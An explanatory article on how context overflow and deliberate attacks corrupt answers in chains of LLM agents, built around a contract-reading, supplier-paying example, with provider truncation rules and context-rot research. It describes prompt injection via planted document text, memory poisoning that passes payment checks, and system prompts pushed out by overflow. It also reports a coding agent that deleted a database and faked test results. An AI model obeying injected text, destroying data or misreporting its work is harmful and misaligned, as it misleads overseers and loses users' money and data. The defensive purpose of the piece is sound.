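# How context overflow and deliberate attacks corrupt answers in multi-agent AI systems

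## What a chain of agents is and how its answers go wrong

A chain of agents is a set of AI programs in which the output of one becomes input to another. Companies build these chains for work too long or too varied for one program, such as reviewing a large stack of documents and then acting on what they contain. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. These models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that exceeds this limit may return an answer that is cut short or invented, or no answer at all. The same can happen when someone plants hostile text in the material the agent reads. The next agent usually receives only the answer, so it may rely on a faulty one.

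### Tokens, windows and the loop

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call (a request and its reply). Input and output share this space, so a very long document leaves less room for the answer. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the window to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used to train the model.

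An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and stores its history. On each turn, the harness sends the model the standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, the history so far and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. The harness then opens the file, adds its contents to the history and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit set by its developers.

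Some harnesses do much more than others. Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness gave them extra tools, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal harness that supplied only screenshots. The model still depended on the harness to send it those screenshots.

The model keeps no record between calls and can read a file, a rule or an earlier message only if the harness includes it in the input. If the harness leaves out page 31 of a contract, the input runs straight from page 30 to page 32 unless the harness adds a notice.

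Anything the harness does include can act as an instruction. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes four security advisories about this problem in OpenClaw, a software framework for running agents. Chat-channel descriptions, error-log headers, link names and file paths all entered the model's input, and an attacker could word any of them as an order. The designers had treated this text as information only. That assumption is sound in ordinary software but fails in a system where, in the paper's words, "the context window is the program".

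When one agent passes a result, a summary or a task to another, engineers call it a handoff. To the receiving model a handoff is simply more input. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) writes this down for a system of six agents:

$$C_i^{(t)} = \bigcup_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} y_j^{(t-1)}$$

Here $C_i^{(t)}$ is the context of agent $i$ in round $t$, which consists only of the outputs $y_j^{(t-1)}$ that its neighbouring agents $j$ wrote in the round before. The formula has no term for the original documents, and nothing in the system it describes checks whether the messages between agents are true. Many real chains do pass some source material along, so this is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

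### A chain that reads contracts and pays suppliers

A company with sixty suppliers might want to know which contracts to renew. A reader agent extracts the prices, payment periods, notice periods and limits on price rises from each contract. An analyst agent compares these terms across suppliers, and a writer agent turns the comparison into a recommendation. A payment agent then renews contracts and releases money based on that recommendation.

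Only the reader handles the contracts. The other three agents work from text derived from the reader's output, so they can't tell a wrong figure in the first handoff from a right one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the same pattern with customer records. One agent extracts the wrong user ID from a conversation, and the next accepts it as valid and retrieves the wrong person's accounts.

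The contract chain also has no agent assigned to challenge the others' work. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, distinguish planners, which divide up a task, from executors, which carry it out, verifiers, which judge the output of others, and refiners, which rewrite it. All four agents here are executors. Adding a verifier would help only if it had something to check their output against. In one of the paper's scenarios, an executor invents a software function that does not exist, and a verifier approves it because earlier work was good.

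The payment agent raises the stakes because a mistaken bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, whereas a mistake in a draft takes an afternoon to fix. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, includes a scenario in which an attacker causes a business assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own, and an employee who trusts the assistant sends the money. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an assistant reports that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks after someone has planted a false entry in the memory those checks rely on. In both examples, a person at the end could have refused the payment, but the contract chain has no such person.

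### Accident and attack

Context overflow occurs when a call needs more tokens than the model's context window allows, or more than a lower limit set by the application. Windows have grown greatly since 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 had one of 2,048 tokens. In late 2026, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists windows of one million tokens for seven models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and 500,000 for five older ones. Other Claude models have 200,000, which Anthropic equates to about 500 pages.

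The limit that applies may also be lower than the one on the model's specification sheet. Anthropic's plan page lists a window of 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in the chat application, while Anthropic's developer document, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, lists one million.

Even a million-token context window can fill up. At Anthropic's rate of 400 tokens a page, sixty contracts of forty pages each come to 960,000 tokens, which leaves 40,000 for instructions, tool results and the answer. Reading the contracts one by one does not help by itself, because each contract stays in the history that the harness sends with the next call. An agent that searches, rereads and corrects itself adds to that history at every turn. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can stay on task across millions of tokens, which is more than any of these windows can hold. On such a task, the harness has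 to drop or shorten older material. A bigger window only partly solves the problem, because models tend to become less accurate as their input grows.

Overflow causes harm even without an attacker. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes cases in which missing history caused agents to make mistakes. In Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, agents treated dead players as alive. Another agent lost track of overall progress and kept working on minor problems, so the task failed. Some of this evidence comes from older models with very small context windows, so it is a poor guide to how often such failures happen now, although the mechanism is the same.

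The meaning of a task can also change without any overflow. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compare delegation to the children's game of telephone, with each agent restating the goal slightly differently until the last one completes an action that nobody asked for. They present this as a scenario and do not measure how common it is. In the contract chain, "list the expensive suppliers" might become "replace the expensive suppliers" after two handoffs.

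The other cause is a deliberate attack. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads to change what the agent does. A supplier could do this in its own contract, which the agent has to read. In a resource-exhaustion attack, someone tries to make agents use far more tokens, time or money than the task needs. An attack can also cause overflow. In tests on a six-agent system, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that one agent's long-winded output could push essential instructions out of another's context window in 28% of attempts.

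*BenchOverflow* (2026) shows that ordinary, unaltered prompts can also make a model produce excessively long output, so a sudden rise in token use does not prove hostile intent. Accidents and attacks still call for different planning. Accidents depend on length and load, so a developer can estimate where they will occur. An attacker chooses the point where a failure would do the most damage, and will try again after the developer fixes the weakness.

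### Truncated, hallucinated or failed

Whatever the cause, the damage reaches the next agent in one of three forms. A truncated output has lost a part because the process reached a limit. A hallucinated output is fluent and complete but contains statements that are false or that the model's sources do not support. A failed output is an error message, a timeout or nothing at all. Either cause can produce any of them:

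| What the analyst receives | After an accidental overflow | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated output | The reader reaches its output limit after supplier 47, and the last thirteen are missing. | One supplier pads its contract so heavily that the terms of others no longer fit. |
| Hallucinated output | The page with the payment period did not fit, and the reader fills in a plausible "30 days". | Hidden text in a contract leads the reader to report a discount that does not exist. |
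| Failed output | The harness sends more than the window holds, and the model's provider rejects the call. | A hostile document sets off endless searches until the budget runs out. |

A failed call is usually the easiest problem to notice, because software can detect it without understanding the text. The harness receives an error code or no response. It can retry the call or alert a person, and meanwhile the analyst has no figures to work with.

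Truncation is harder to detect. A model's response normally includes a stop reason, a field that records why the model stopped writing, and a harness can check this field to find an answer that was cut off. But if the harness dropped thirteen contracts from the input before the call, the model may finish its answer normally, and the stop reason will not show the loss. A hallucination leaves no mark in the response, so a person or program has to compare the content with the evidence to find it.

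Some failures look like successes. Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a declined request returns HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, with a stop reason of "refusal". A harness that checks only for error codes would record the refusal as a completed call.

An agent can also hide a failure by making up text. In an incident that OWASP describes, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a real database and then produced false test results that hid the loss. When this happens in a chain, the next agent receives a hallucination instead of a report of the failure.

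### False, or merely unsupported

The definition of hallucination covers two kinds of error. A factuality error is a statement that contradicts real-world facts. A faithfulness error is a statement that the evidence supplied to the model does not support. The two often occur together, as when a contract sets a payment period of 30 days and the model reading it reports 60. Simple checks miss the cases where only one of the two occurs.

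Suppose the reader never receives the page with the notice period and guesses 90 days, which happens to be correct. The answer is true but unfaithful to the pages it received, and guessing on another contract could produce a false one. Now suppose the contract caps price rises at 3%, but a later amendment, which did not fit in the context window, raised the cap to 5%. The reader reports 3%, which is faithful to the pages it received but wrong. A checker that compares the answer with those same pages will approve it.

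Attackers can exploit the same weakness by corrupting the evidence instead of the agent's reasoning. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker supplies false exchange rates, and agents negotiate currency deals at unrealistic values. The agents may reproduce the supplied rates exactly, so a faithfulness test, which compares an answer with its source, would find no error. Such a test is still useful for catching invented claims, but it cannot show that the source was complete or accurate.

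### Where OWASP puts the problem

OWASP, best known for its ranked lists of software risks, covers this subject in three publications. Its agentic threat guide, version 1.1 of December 2025, lists seventeen numbered threats. T4, Resource Overload, covers attackers who deliberately exhaust an agent's computing power, memory or outside services. OWASP argues that agents are more exposed than simple chatbots because they can start tasks on their own and set other agents to work, which can multiply the resources they use. T5, Cascading Hallucination Attacks, covers false information that spreads and grows. It can spread within one agent, through the agent's memory or its review of its own work, or between agents, through their messages.

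The second publication, also from December 2025, lists ten risks. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario summarise entry ASI08, Cascading Failures, as false signals that run through automated pipelines with escalating impact. In Sotiropoulos's example from cyber defence, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and the agents after it shut down services in response. This entry fits the contract chain best because its definition covers a simple fault as well as a malicious event.

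OWASP (2026) released the third, a new edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models, in August 2026. It is based on thousands of recorded incidents as well as expert opinion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that Unbounded Consumption, in which an application allows excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, rose from tenth place to sixth. It is still listed as LLM10 in older documents, including the agentic threat guide. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Its definition includes incorrect, unsupported and incomplete information, so it covers both kinds of hallucination and can also cover a truncated answer that looks complete.

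Nguyen and colleagues scored sixteen security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3% coverage. That figure depends on their list of threats, which they drew up with generative AI and an expert reviewed. The larger gap for the contract chain is that OWASP's lists put little emphasis on accidental overflow. T4 and T5 both assume an attacker, and none of the entries above is named after context overflow, so a team using the lists as a checklist would need to add accidental overflow to them.

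## Working out how many tokens a call needs and what happens at the limit

A harness can work out before each call whether the call will fit. Everything it sends counts towards the limit, and so does the answer:

$$I + D + H + A \le L$$

$I$ is the number of tokens in the instructions and tool definitions, $D$ the number in the documents, $H$ the number in the history and $A$ the number reserved for the answer. $L$ is the token limit, which is either the model's context window or a lower limit that the application sets.

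### The reader's budget

Suppose the reader agent in the contract chain runs on a model with a 200,000-token window. Its instructions and tool definitions take up 12,000 tokens and its history 30,000. It has to read nine contracts of 16,000 tokens each, plus 6,000 tokens of amendments, for a total of 150,000. Its developers reserve 16,000 tokens for the answer.

$$12{,}000 + 150{,}000 + 30{,}000 + 16{,}000 = 208{,}000$$

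The call is 8,000 tokens over the limit, although the 192,000 input tokens fit on their own. What happens next depends on how the service treats the space reserved for the model's answer.

Hidden reasoning is easy to leave out of this sum. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these tokens count as output even when the developer never sees them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that they also take up room in the context window. They may count again on later calls. By default, Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the history for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models but strips it out for older ones, so a team that upgrades its model could see the history grow faster without changing its own code.

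The limit itself needs checking too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, but divides it into at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. The full set of sixty contracts, at 960,000 tokens, would fit within the window but exceed the input limit. The limit can also depend on the hosting company. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic listed a one-million-token window for Claude Opus 4.8 on its own service and on two other clouds, but 200,000 tokens on Microsoft Foundry.

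Some limits don't depend on token count. Claude models with a 200,000-token window accept at most 100 images or PDF pages per request. Nine forty-page contracts come to 360 pages, so the harness would have to send extracted text instead of the PDFs.

### What the analyst receives

A service can respond to the reader's call in three ways, and each leaves the analyst agent with something different.

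It may reject the call with an error, leaving the analyst without figures. The same request would fail again, so the harness has to shorten the input or reserve less space for the answer. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code first retries with a lower output limit, and if no reduction will fit, it replaces older history with a summary. For the reader, the lower limit would be 8,000 tokens. The retry would go through, but any answer longer than that would be cut short.

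A service may instead drop the oldest items until the call fits. Here it needs to free 8,000 tokens. If it removes only whole items and the oldest is the first contract, it drops 16,000 tokens and the reader works from eight contracts. The analyst receives terms for eight suppliers, with a normal stop reason, and cannot tell that a ninth is missing unless someone gave it a separate list. If the oldest item was a message telling the reader to convert all prices to euros, the analyst would get terms for all nine suppliers, but some prices would be in the wrong currency.

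Finally, the service may accept the call and let the model write until the window is full, which happens after 8,000 tokens. That is enough for an answer that needs only 6,000. But if the reader writes 1,600 tokens on each contract, it would need 14,400 in all and will stop after the fifth supplier. If it also uses 3,200 tokens for reasoning, it will stop after the third. When the harness passes on only the text, the analyst receives a shorter list that ends at a natural break.

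Asking the model to continue, the usual remedy for a cut-off answer, does not work here. The 8,000 tokens it has already written would become part of the next input, which would then fill the window and leave no room for more output, so the harness has to remove something from the input first.

### Anthropic's rules

*Understanding the context window*, an older Anthropic documentation page, describes a change in how the service handled oversized calls, beginning with Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the input and output together exceeded the window, the service returned an error instead of "silently truncating the context".

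Anthropic currently rejects any call whose input alone exceeds the window, returning error 400, the web's standard code for a bad request, with the message "prompt is too long". If the input fits but leaves less room than the call reserves for the answer, Claude 4.5 and newer models still accept the call. If the answer then fills the window, it ends with the stop reason `model_context_window_exceeded`. Earlier models return an error unless the developer opts in to the newer behaviour. The reader's call would therefore fail by default on an older Claude model but succeed on Claude Haiku 4.5, with an answer of at most 8,000 tokens.

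Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven stop reasons. An answer that reaches the token limit the developer set for it ends with `max_tokens`, and the developer can fix this by raising the limit. A full context window has a separate stop reason, and raising the limit doesn't help there. `pause_turn` appears when the model has been using tools on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, and reaches the number of rounds allowed in one request (ten by default). The work is unfinished, and the harness has to send the response back for the model to continue.

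The normal stop reason, `end_turn`, does not guarantee an answer. Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and this stop reason, particularly after a tool result. According to Anthropic, this happens when a harness adds text straight after each tool result, because the model continues the pattern by ending its turn where user input would come. A harness that relied only on the stop reason would record the empty response as a finished task.

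### OpenAI's rules

The Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for developers, has a `truncation` setting. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the default value, "disabled", makes an oversized input fail with a 400 error. The other value, "auto", drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the input fits.

OpenAI has deprecated this setting, and its guides cover compaction as a way to manage long conversations. Existing harnesses may still use "auto", however, and its documented behavior has changed. *Class Response.Truncation*, an older reference page for OpenAI's Java library, describes "auto" as dropping items from the middle of the conversation, while the current description has it dropping them from the start. A developer who put important rules at the start because of the older description would lose them first under the current one.

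The response includes the truncation setting that applied, but none of its documented fields lists the items that were dropped. The harness can still detect the loss by comparing token counts. If it sent 192,000 tokens and the response shows 176,000 input tokens, then 16,000 tokens are missing, about the length of a contract.

OpenAI marks an unfinished response as `incomplete` in a status field and lists four possible reasons: the output limit, a limit on messages, a content filter, or a new instruction that arrived while the model was writing. None refers specifically to a full context window. OpenAI's *Conversation state* warns only that tokens beyond the window limit "may be truncated".

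| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI Responses API |
|---|---|---|
| The model finished | `end_turn` | status `completed` |
| The answer reached the output limit for the call | `max_tokens` | status `incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` |
| The answer filled the window | `model_context_window_exceeded` on Claude 4.5 and newer | no separate reason |
| The input alone was too long | 400 error | 400 error, or dropped items under "auto" |
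| The model is waiting for the harness to run a tool | `tool_use` | a function call in the output |
| A safety filter stopped the answer | `refusal` | status `incomplete`, reason `content_filter` |

An incomplete response can also contain no answer. In a developer forum thread, *Responses API* (2026), a user limited the model GPT-5.2 Codex to 400 output tokens. All five attempts at high reasoning effort came back blank because the model had used up the limit on reasoning, while no attempts at low effort came back blank. The samples are tiny, but the results fit OpenAI's warning that a developer can pay for reasoning tokens and receive no visible response. A harness that reads only the text field would pass an empty string to the next agent.

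OpenAI's Realtime API reserves room for the answer and, by default, drops old messages when the conversation no longer fits in the remaining space. In an example from *Class RealtimeTruncation*, a model with a 32,000-token window and a 4,096-token output limit can hold 28,224 tokens before truncation starts. Developers can turn truncation off and receive an error instead.

### Other hosts and local servers

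Companies that host models for others often copy these conventions, though the details differ. FriendliAI's *What is context length, and what limits apply to it?* (2026) warns that a request may fail if its input and requested output together exceed the window. FriendliAI marks a cut-off answer with the reason "length". It also sets output limits by customer tier, so the same request could produce a full answer on one account and a truncated one on another. Open Responses specifies a common interface across providers. Its *Reference Endpoints* requires fields for the truncation setting, the status and the details of an incomplete response, so a harness written for the specification could check the same fields with every provider that follows it.

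Programs such as Ollama and vLLM run a model on a company's own computers. Whoever starts the server can choose the context length, and may pick one well below what the model supports because long contexts use a lot of memory. What happens to an oversized prompt depends on the program, its version and its settings, so it is safest to test the installed copy. A developer can put an invented supplier code at the very start of a prompt, add harmless text until the prompt is over the limit, and ask for the code at the end. An error means the server rejects oversized input. If the server returns an answer without the code, it has probably dropped the beginning.

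### Reports of truncation below the stated limit

Some developers have reported losing text long before they reached the documented limit. In a forum thread called *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a user of GPT-5.2, which has a 400,000-token window, sent about 100,000 tokens with truncation set to "auto", and the response listed only about 72,000 input tokens.

Another user reproduced the problem with OpenAI's token counter. A text of about 700,000 characters came to 136,958 tokens with truncation disabled and 72,002 with "auto". When the user split a text of the same length into two pieces of 350,000 characters, both went through intact, but a single piece of 400,000 was truncated. This suggests a limit of about 70,000 tokens on each item, separate from the limit on the whole input. OpenAI did not confirm this in the thread, and the behaviour may since have changed. If the limit still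 applies, a reader that sent all its contracts as one 150,000-token item would lose more than half of them.

Other reports are harder to interpret. In *Responses API: how to manage context size?*, a developer frequently got errors for exceeding the context window, despite using a short system prompt and short messages. The developer suspected the stored conversation history or file search results, which OpenAI's service added to the input. In *could not finish the message because max tokens or*, a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud got output-limit errors on requests of about 12,000 tokens. Retries usually worked, which suggests a temporary fault more than a problem with the size of the requests. In *Max_output_tokens when using gpt 5.5 xhigh detailed reasoning*, a GPT-5.5 user seemed to hit a limit of 272,000 tokens, and another participant thought this was a bug because the window should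 have been 400,000.

These threads don't show how common such problems are, but they are a good reason to compare the number of tokens sent with the number the service reports.

### Tool calls and data that stop halfway

Agents often return data for other software to read, usually in JSON, a text format that puts labelled values inside brackets. OpenAI also sends tool call details in JSON. If the answer stops partway through, the closing bracket is missing and an ordinary JSON reader reports an error, so truncated JSON is one of the easier failures to catch.

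Anthropic and OpenAI both give the harness a way to catch an incomplete tool call early. When a Claude response has the stop reason `max_tokens`, it may end with an incomplete tool call, and Anthropic advises resending the request with a higher limit. OpenAI gives each tool call its own status, which can be "incomplete".

Truncation is more dangerous in data without a closing mark. Suppose the reader returns a plain table with one supplier per line. If the answer stops after the fifth line, the result is still a valid table of five suppliers. If it stops in the middle of a line, the last figure may also be wrong. A price of 48500 cut after two digits becomes 48, which software will accept as a number. Some harnesses also repair broken JSON by adding the missing brackets, which turns an obvious error into a short list that looks complete.

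If the service drops a contract from the input, the output can be valid JSON and still omit that supplier. The harness sent nine contracts, so it can require nine records and reject any other number. The reader can't supply the correct total because it received only eight contracts.

An interrupted response with several tool calls can also lead to duplicate actions. Suppose the payment agent orders four payments and the connection drops during the fourth. If the harness runs the first three as they arrive and then repeats the whole request, it may pay three suppliers twice. Anthropic designed Claude Code to avoid this by keeping the completed tool calls, running them, and continuing from their results with a notice that the response may be incomplete. Before version 2.1.199, Claude Code discarded the partial response if a server error arrived after some calls were complete.

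### The AWS example

AWS's *Context window overflow* explains overflow using an imaginary window of 20 tokens. The window holds a system prompt that tells a chatbot to be helpful and answer questions. When a user asks for the largest state in the USA, everything fits and the bot answers "Alaska."

In the second version, the user adds instructions to be mischievous and call everyone a potato. The message is now too long for the window. Each extra token pushes out the oldest one, starting with "You" and "are" from the system prompt, until the original instructions are gone and only the user's remain. The bot answers "You are a potato. Alaska." The answer also takes up space, so by the time the bot finishes, part of the user's message has been pushed out too.

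The example clearly shows how dropping the oldest text can remove a rule. It is weaker evidence that overflow caused the odd reply, because a chatbot might have followed the potato instruction even with its system prompt intact. A fair test would send the same instruction in a window large enough to hold everything.

AWS then describes context windows in general as "first in, first out" buffers, in which each new token pushes out the oldest. Current documentation does not support this as a general rule. Anthropic's developer service keeps earlier turns in full and rejects input that is too long. Anthropic mentions "first in, first out" only as an option for chat applications. OpenAI also returns an error by default. Its "auto" setting comes closest to the AWS description, but it drops whole items instead of single tokens, and OpenAI once documented it as removing them from the middle. Whether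 old text is dropped therefore depends on the service or the harness, and a builder can often turn this behaviour off.

The article is right that overflow can also happen at a lower limit set by the application. A harness that removes the oldest text to stay within this limit would behave much like the 20-token example.

AWS makes a more serious claim in another example, where the prompt contains a question about resetting a password, a very long run of filler, and a request for the names of other users. The model returns a table of five people, including John Doe and Jane Smith, which AWS presents as sensitive information that overflow exposed.

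The table of names is better evidence of hallucination than of a leak. John Doe is the standard American placeholder for an unknown man, the other names are very common, and a model asked for a table of names can easily make one up. AWS does not match the names to real customers or to records in the training data, and does not report what happens without the filler. A convincing test would put an invented, highly unusual name in data that the model should not reveal, then check whether the name appears only when the prompt overflows.

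### Choices for a builder

The most useful step is to count a request's tokens before sending it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tools for this. The count should cover the finished request, including every document and tool definition, because an estimate based on characters can be badly wrong. For example, AWS notes that replacing spaces with underscores makes text harder to split into tokens and can raise the count. Developers can also use this check to cap how much text a hostile document adds.

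The reader's input would come to 192,000 tokens. Adding the 16,000 reserved for the answer gives 208,000, so the harness can detect that the call would exceed the 200,000-token limit before sending it. Moving one contract to a separate call would reduce the total, including the reserve, to 192,000, leaving 8,000 to spare. The harness could also summarise older history, but a summary may lose details the agent still needs.

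If a model reasons before answering, the reserved space must hold both the reasoning and the answer. A full answer on nine contracts needs 14,400 tokens, so a reserve of 16,000 leaves only 1,600 for reasoning. Moving two contracts to another call shortens the answer to 11,200 tokens and leaves 4,800 for reasoning. Anthropic offers a simpler method: request a very large answer and check the stop reason to see whether the window filled up. This avoids counting tokens, but the harness can detect the problem only after the operator has paid for an incomplete answer.

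For a chain that pays suppliers, an error is better than silently losing text. On OpenAI's service, this means leaving truncation disabled. Newer Claude models accept calls like the reader's, so the harness has to add up the tokens itself and stop the call if the total exceeds the limit. For a casual chatbot, dropping old text is better, because losing a greeting does little harm and an error would annoy the user.

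The harness should also read the stop reason on every call and treat any unexpected value as a sign of unfinished work. Developers who copy sample code should check how it handles stop reasons. One of Anthropic's examples is meant to repeat a request until the answer is complete, but it checks only for `max_tokens`. If the context window fills up instead, the loop ends and the function returns the partial text as if it were complete.

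When an answer is streamed, meaning it arrives piece by piece, the stop reason is empty at the start and arrives only near the end. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* also warns that an error can occur after the service has already sent a success code. If a stream ends without a stop reason, the harness should mark the answer as incomplete and keep that mark when passing the answer on.

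## Recognising answers damaged by long or incomplete context

An answer can be wrong even when the call fits within every limit and ends with a normal stop reason. Sometimes the model receives the evidence but uses it badly because the input is long, which is called context rot. Other times the evidence never reaches the model, and the model fills the gap with something plausible. Either way, the analyst agent in the contract chain receives a complete record with a false figure in it. The two problems need different remedies, because shortening the input can reduce context rot but can't restore a missing page.

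### Context rot

*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to use evidence from the middle of a long input. The most common test for this problem is the "needle in a haystack", in which a tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Models do very well on the simplest version, where the question and the hidden sentence share words.

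Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on harder versions of the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find a piece of information (the needle) in a long text. Chroma, which works on retrieval (picking out the relevant text for a model), kept the questions the same and varied the amount of surrounding text, testing eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning. Adding even one distractor, a sentence on the same topic that doesn't answer the question, lowered accuracy further. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test.

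A stack of supplier contracts is full of distractors, because every contract has its own notice period and its own cap on price rises.

Chroma also asked the models 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and a focused version with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. All the models did much better on the focused version. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often replied that they couldn't find the answer, even when it was in the history. In the distractor test, GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often, which in a payment chain is much more dangerous than replying "not found".

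The chat test can't show whether a model failed to find the evidence or found it and reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence first, then filler, then the question, and separately asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000-token inputs, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on short inputs.

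Reported accuracy losses ranged from 13.9% to 85% across five models and several tasks. Accuracy fell even when the filler was only blank space. It also fell for two open models when the researchers blocked them from attending to the filler, so distraction can't fully explain the losses.

The closed models' scores mostly fell less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score fell 7 points on school maths problems and 1 point on multiple-choice questions. The results for Claude are less certain, because the paper's table has identical figures for two different tasks.

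Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers in a new call that contains only that evidence and the question. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral's 7B model from 35.5% to 66.7%. The reader agent could do the same by copying out a price clause and then interpreting it in a fresh call. If it copies the wrong clause, the second call will repeat the mistake.

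### How much of the effect remains in 2026

The effect is now much smaller in the best models, at least for finding facts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to one million tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24.3% lower for the whole range than for lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 60.5% for GLM-4.7 with reasoning off.

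The average probably overstates context rot, because the test software cut text from the middle of inputs that were too long for a model's window, and some models lost evidence. Score drops also varied by task. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3, while its score for learning from examples in the input stayed at about 98 over the whole range.

Other results from 2026 each compare one model at two context lengths. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find the right one of eight similar items in a long conversation. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 puzzles along with hundreds or thousands of irrelevant ones. Agentpedia reports Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5 on searching a network of linked points. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of outputs.

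| Model and task | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one of eight similar items | 100% at 256,000–512,000 tokens | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same task | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
| GPT-5.5, puzzles | 44.2% at about 99,000 | 42.0% at about 791,000 |
| Claude Mythos 5, network search | 91.1 at 256,000 | 79.4 at 1 million |
| Jev, questions on long texts | 93.5% at 4,000–8,000 | 74.5% at about 20,000 |

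The puzzle test isolates the effect of length best because only the padding changed. Scores dropped by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, but the shorter input was already about 99,000 tokens, so the test would miss any loss below that length. The Mythos and Jev results are harder to interpret because more than length changed. A longer network search involves a bigger network, which makes the task harder, and Jev's long texts came with different questions from its short ones.

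Some models also still do worst when the evidence is near the middle of the input. *General Decision Models* found this for Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 in a separate test with inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

*LEAPS* (2026) found that as context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, models' ability to recall facts stayed fairly steady, but their ability to track a changing state declined. Finding the price cap in a contract only takes recall, while working out the current cap after three amendments requires tracking. A reader could therefore pass a needle test and still report an outdated cap.

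Agents have a further problem because a long history usually means many dependent steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites research in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same task came inside a longer history. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the number of dependent steps mattered more than length. Each doubling of the steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with an ordinary history and 33% with a padded one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a compressed history, each doubling cut the odds by half. Crudely shortening the history can therefore make an agent worse, since it may remove details that later steps need.

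### When the evidence is missing

Suppose the harness drops the page that gives a supplier's notice period, but the reader still has to report the period. The right answer is "not stated". In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how often 35 open-weight models (models anyone can download) invent an answer instead. Roig generated documents from a database of made-up facts, so the correct answers were known and the models could not have learned them in training. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about details that a particular document left out.

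With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions and the median model to about 25%. Only 11 models could take 200,000 tokens, and all of them invented answers more than 10% of the time. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to almost 70% at 200,000. Models are therefore more likely to invent an answer when the evidence is missing from a long input than from a short one, perhaps because it is harder to establish that something appears nowhere in a long text.

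A model could be good at finding facts and still invent answers when the information was missing. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90% of questions whose answer was in a single document, but invented answers to 53% of questions about missing information. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero was not reliably safer. A higher temperature produced fewer invented answers in 53% of the combinations Roig tested.

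Roig tested no closed models, so these rates may not apply to the strongest systems. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, where lower is better, scores improved within a few months from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, although the benchmark is not comparable with Roig's questions.

Models also describe images they never received. *MIRAGE* (2026) calls this failure a mirage and notes that it can happen after a failed upload, with no warning to the user. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that read images on 19,004 samples, some with an unrelated image or only noise. The models gave mirage answers at rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. A separate program cut the rate to 7.5% by checking whether the image matched the question and withholding the answer if it did not.

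The contract chain could have this problem if it reads scanned pages. If a harness deletes old scans to stay under an image limit but leaves the questions about them in the history, it creates the same conditions as a failed upload.

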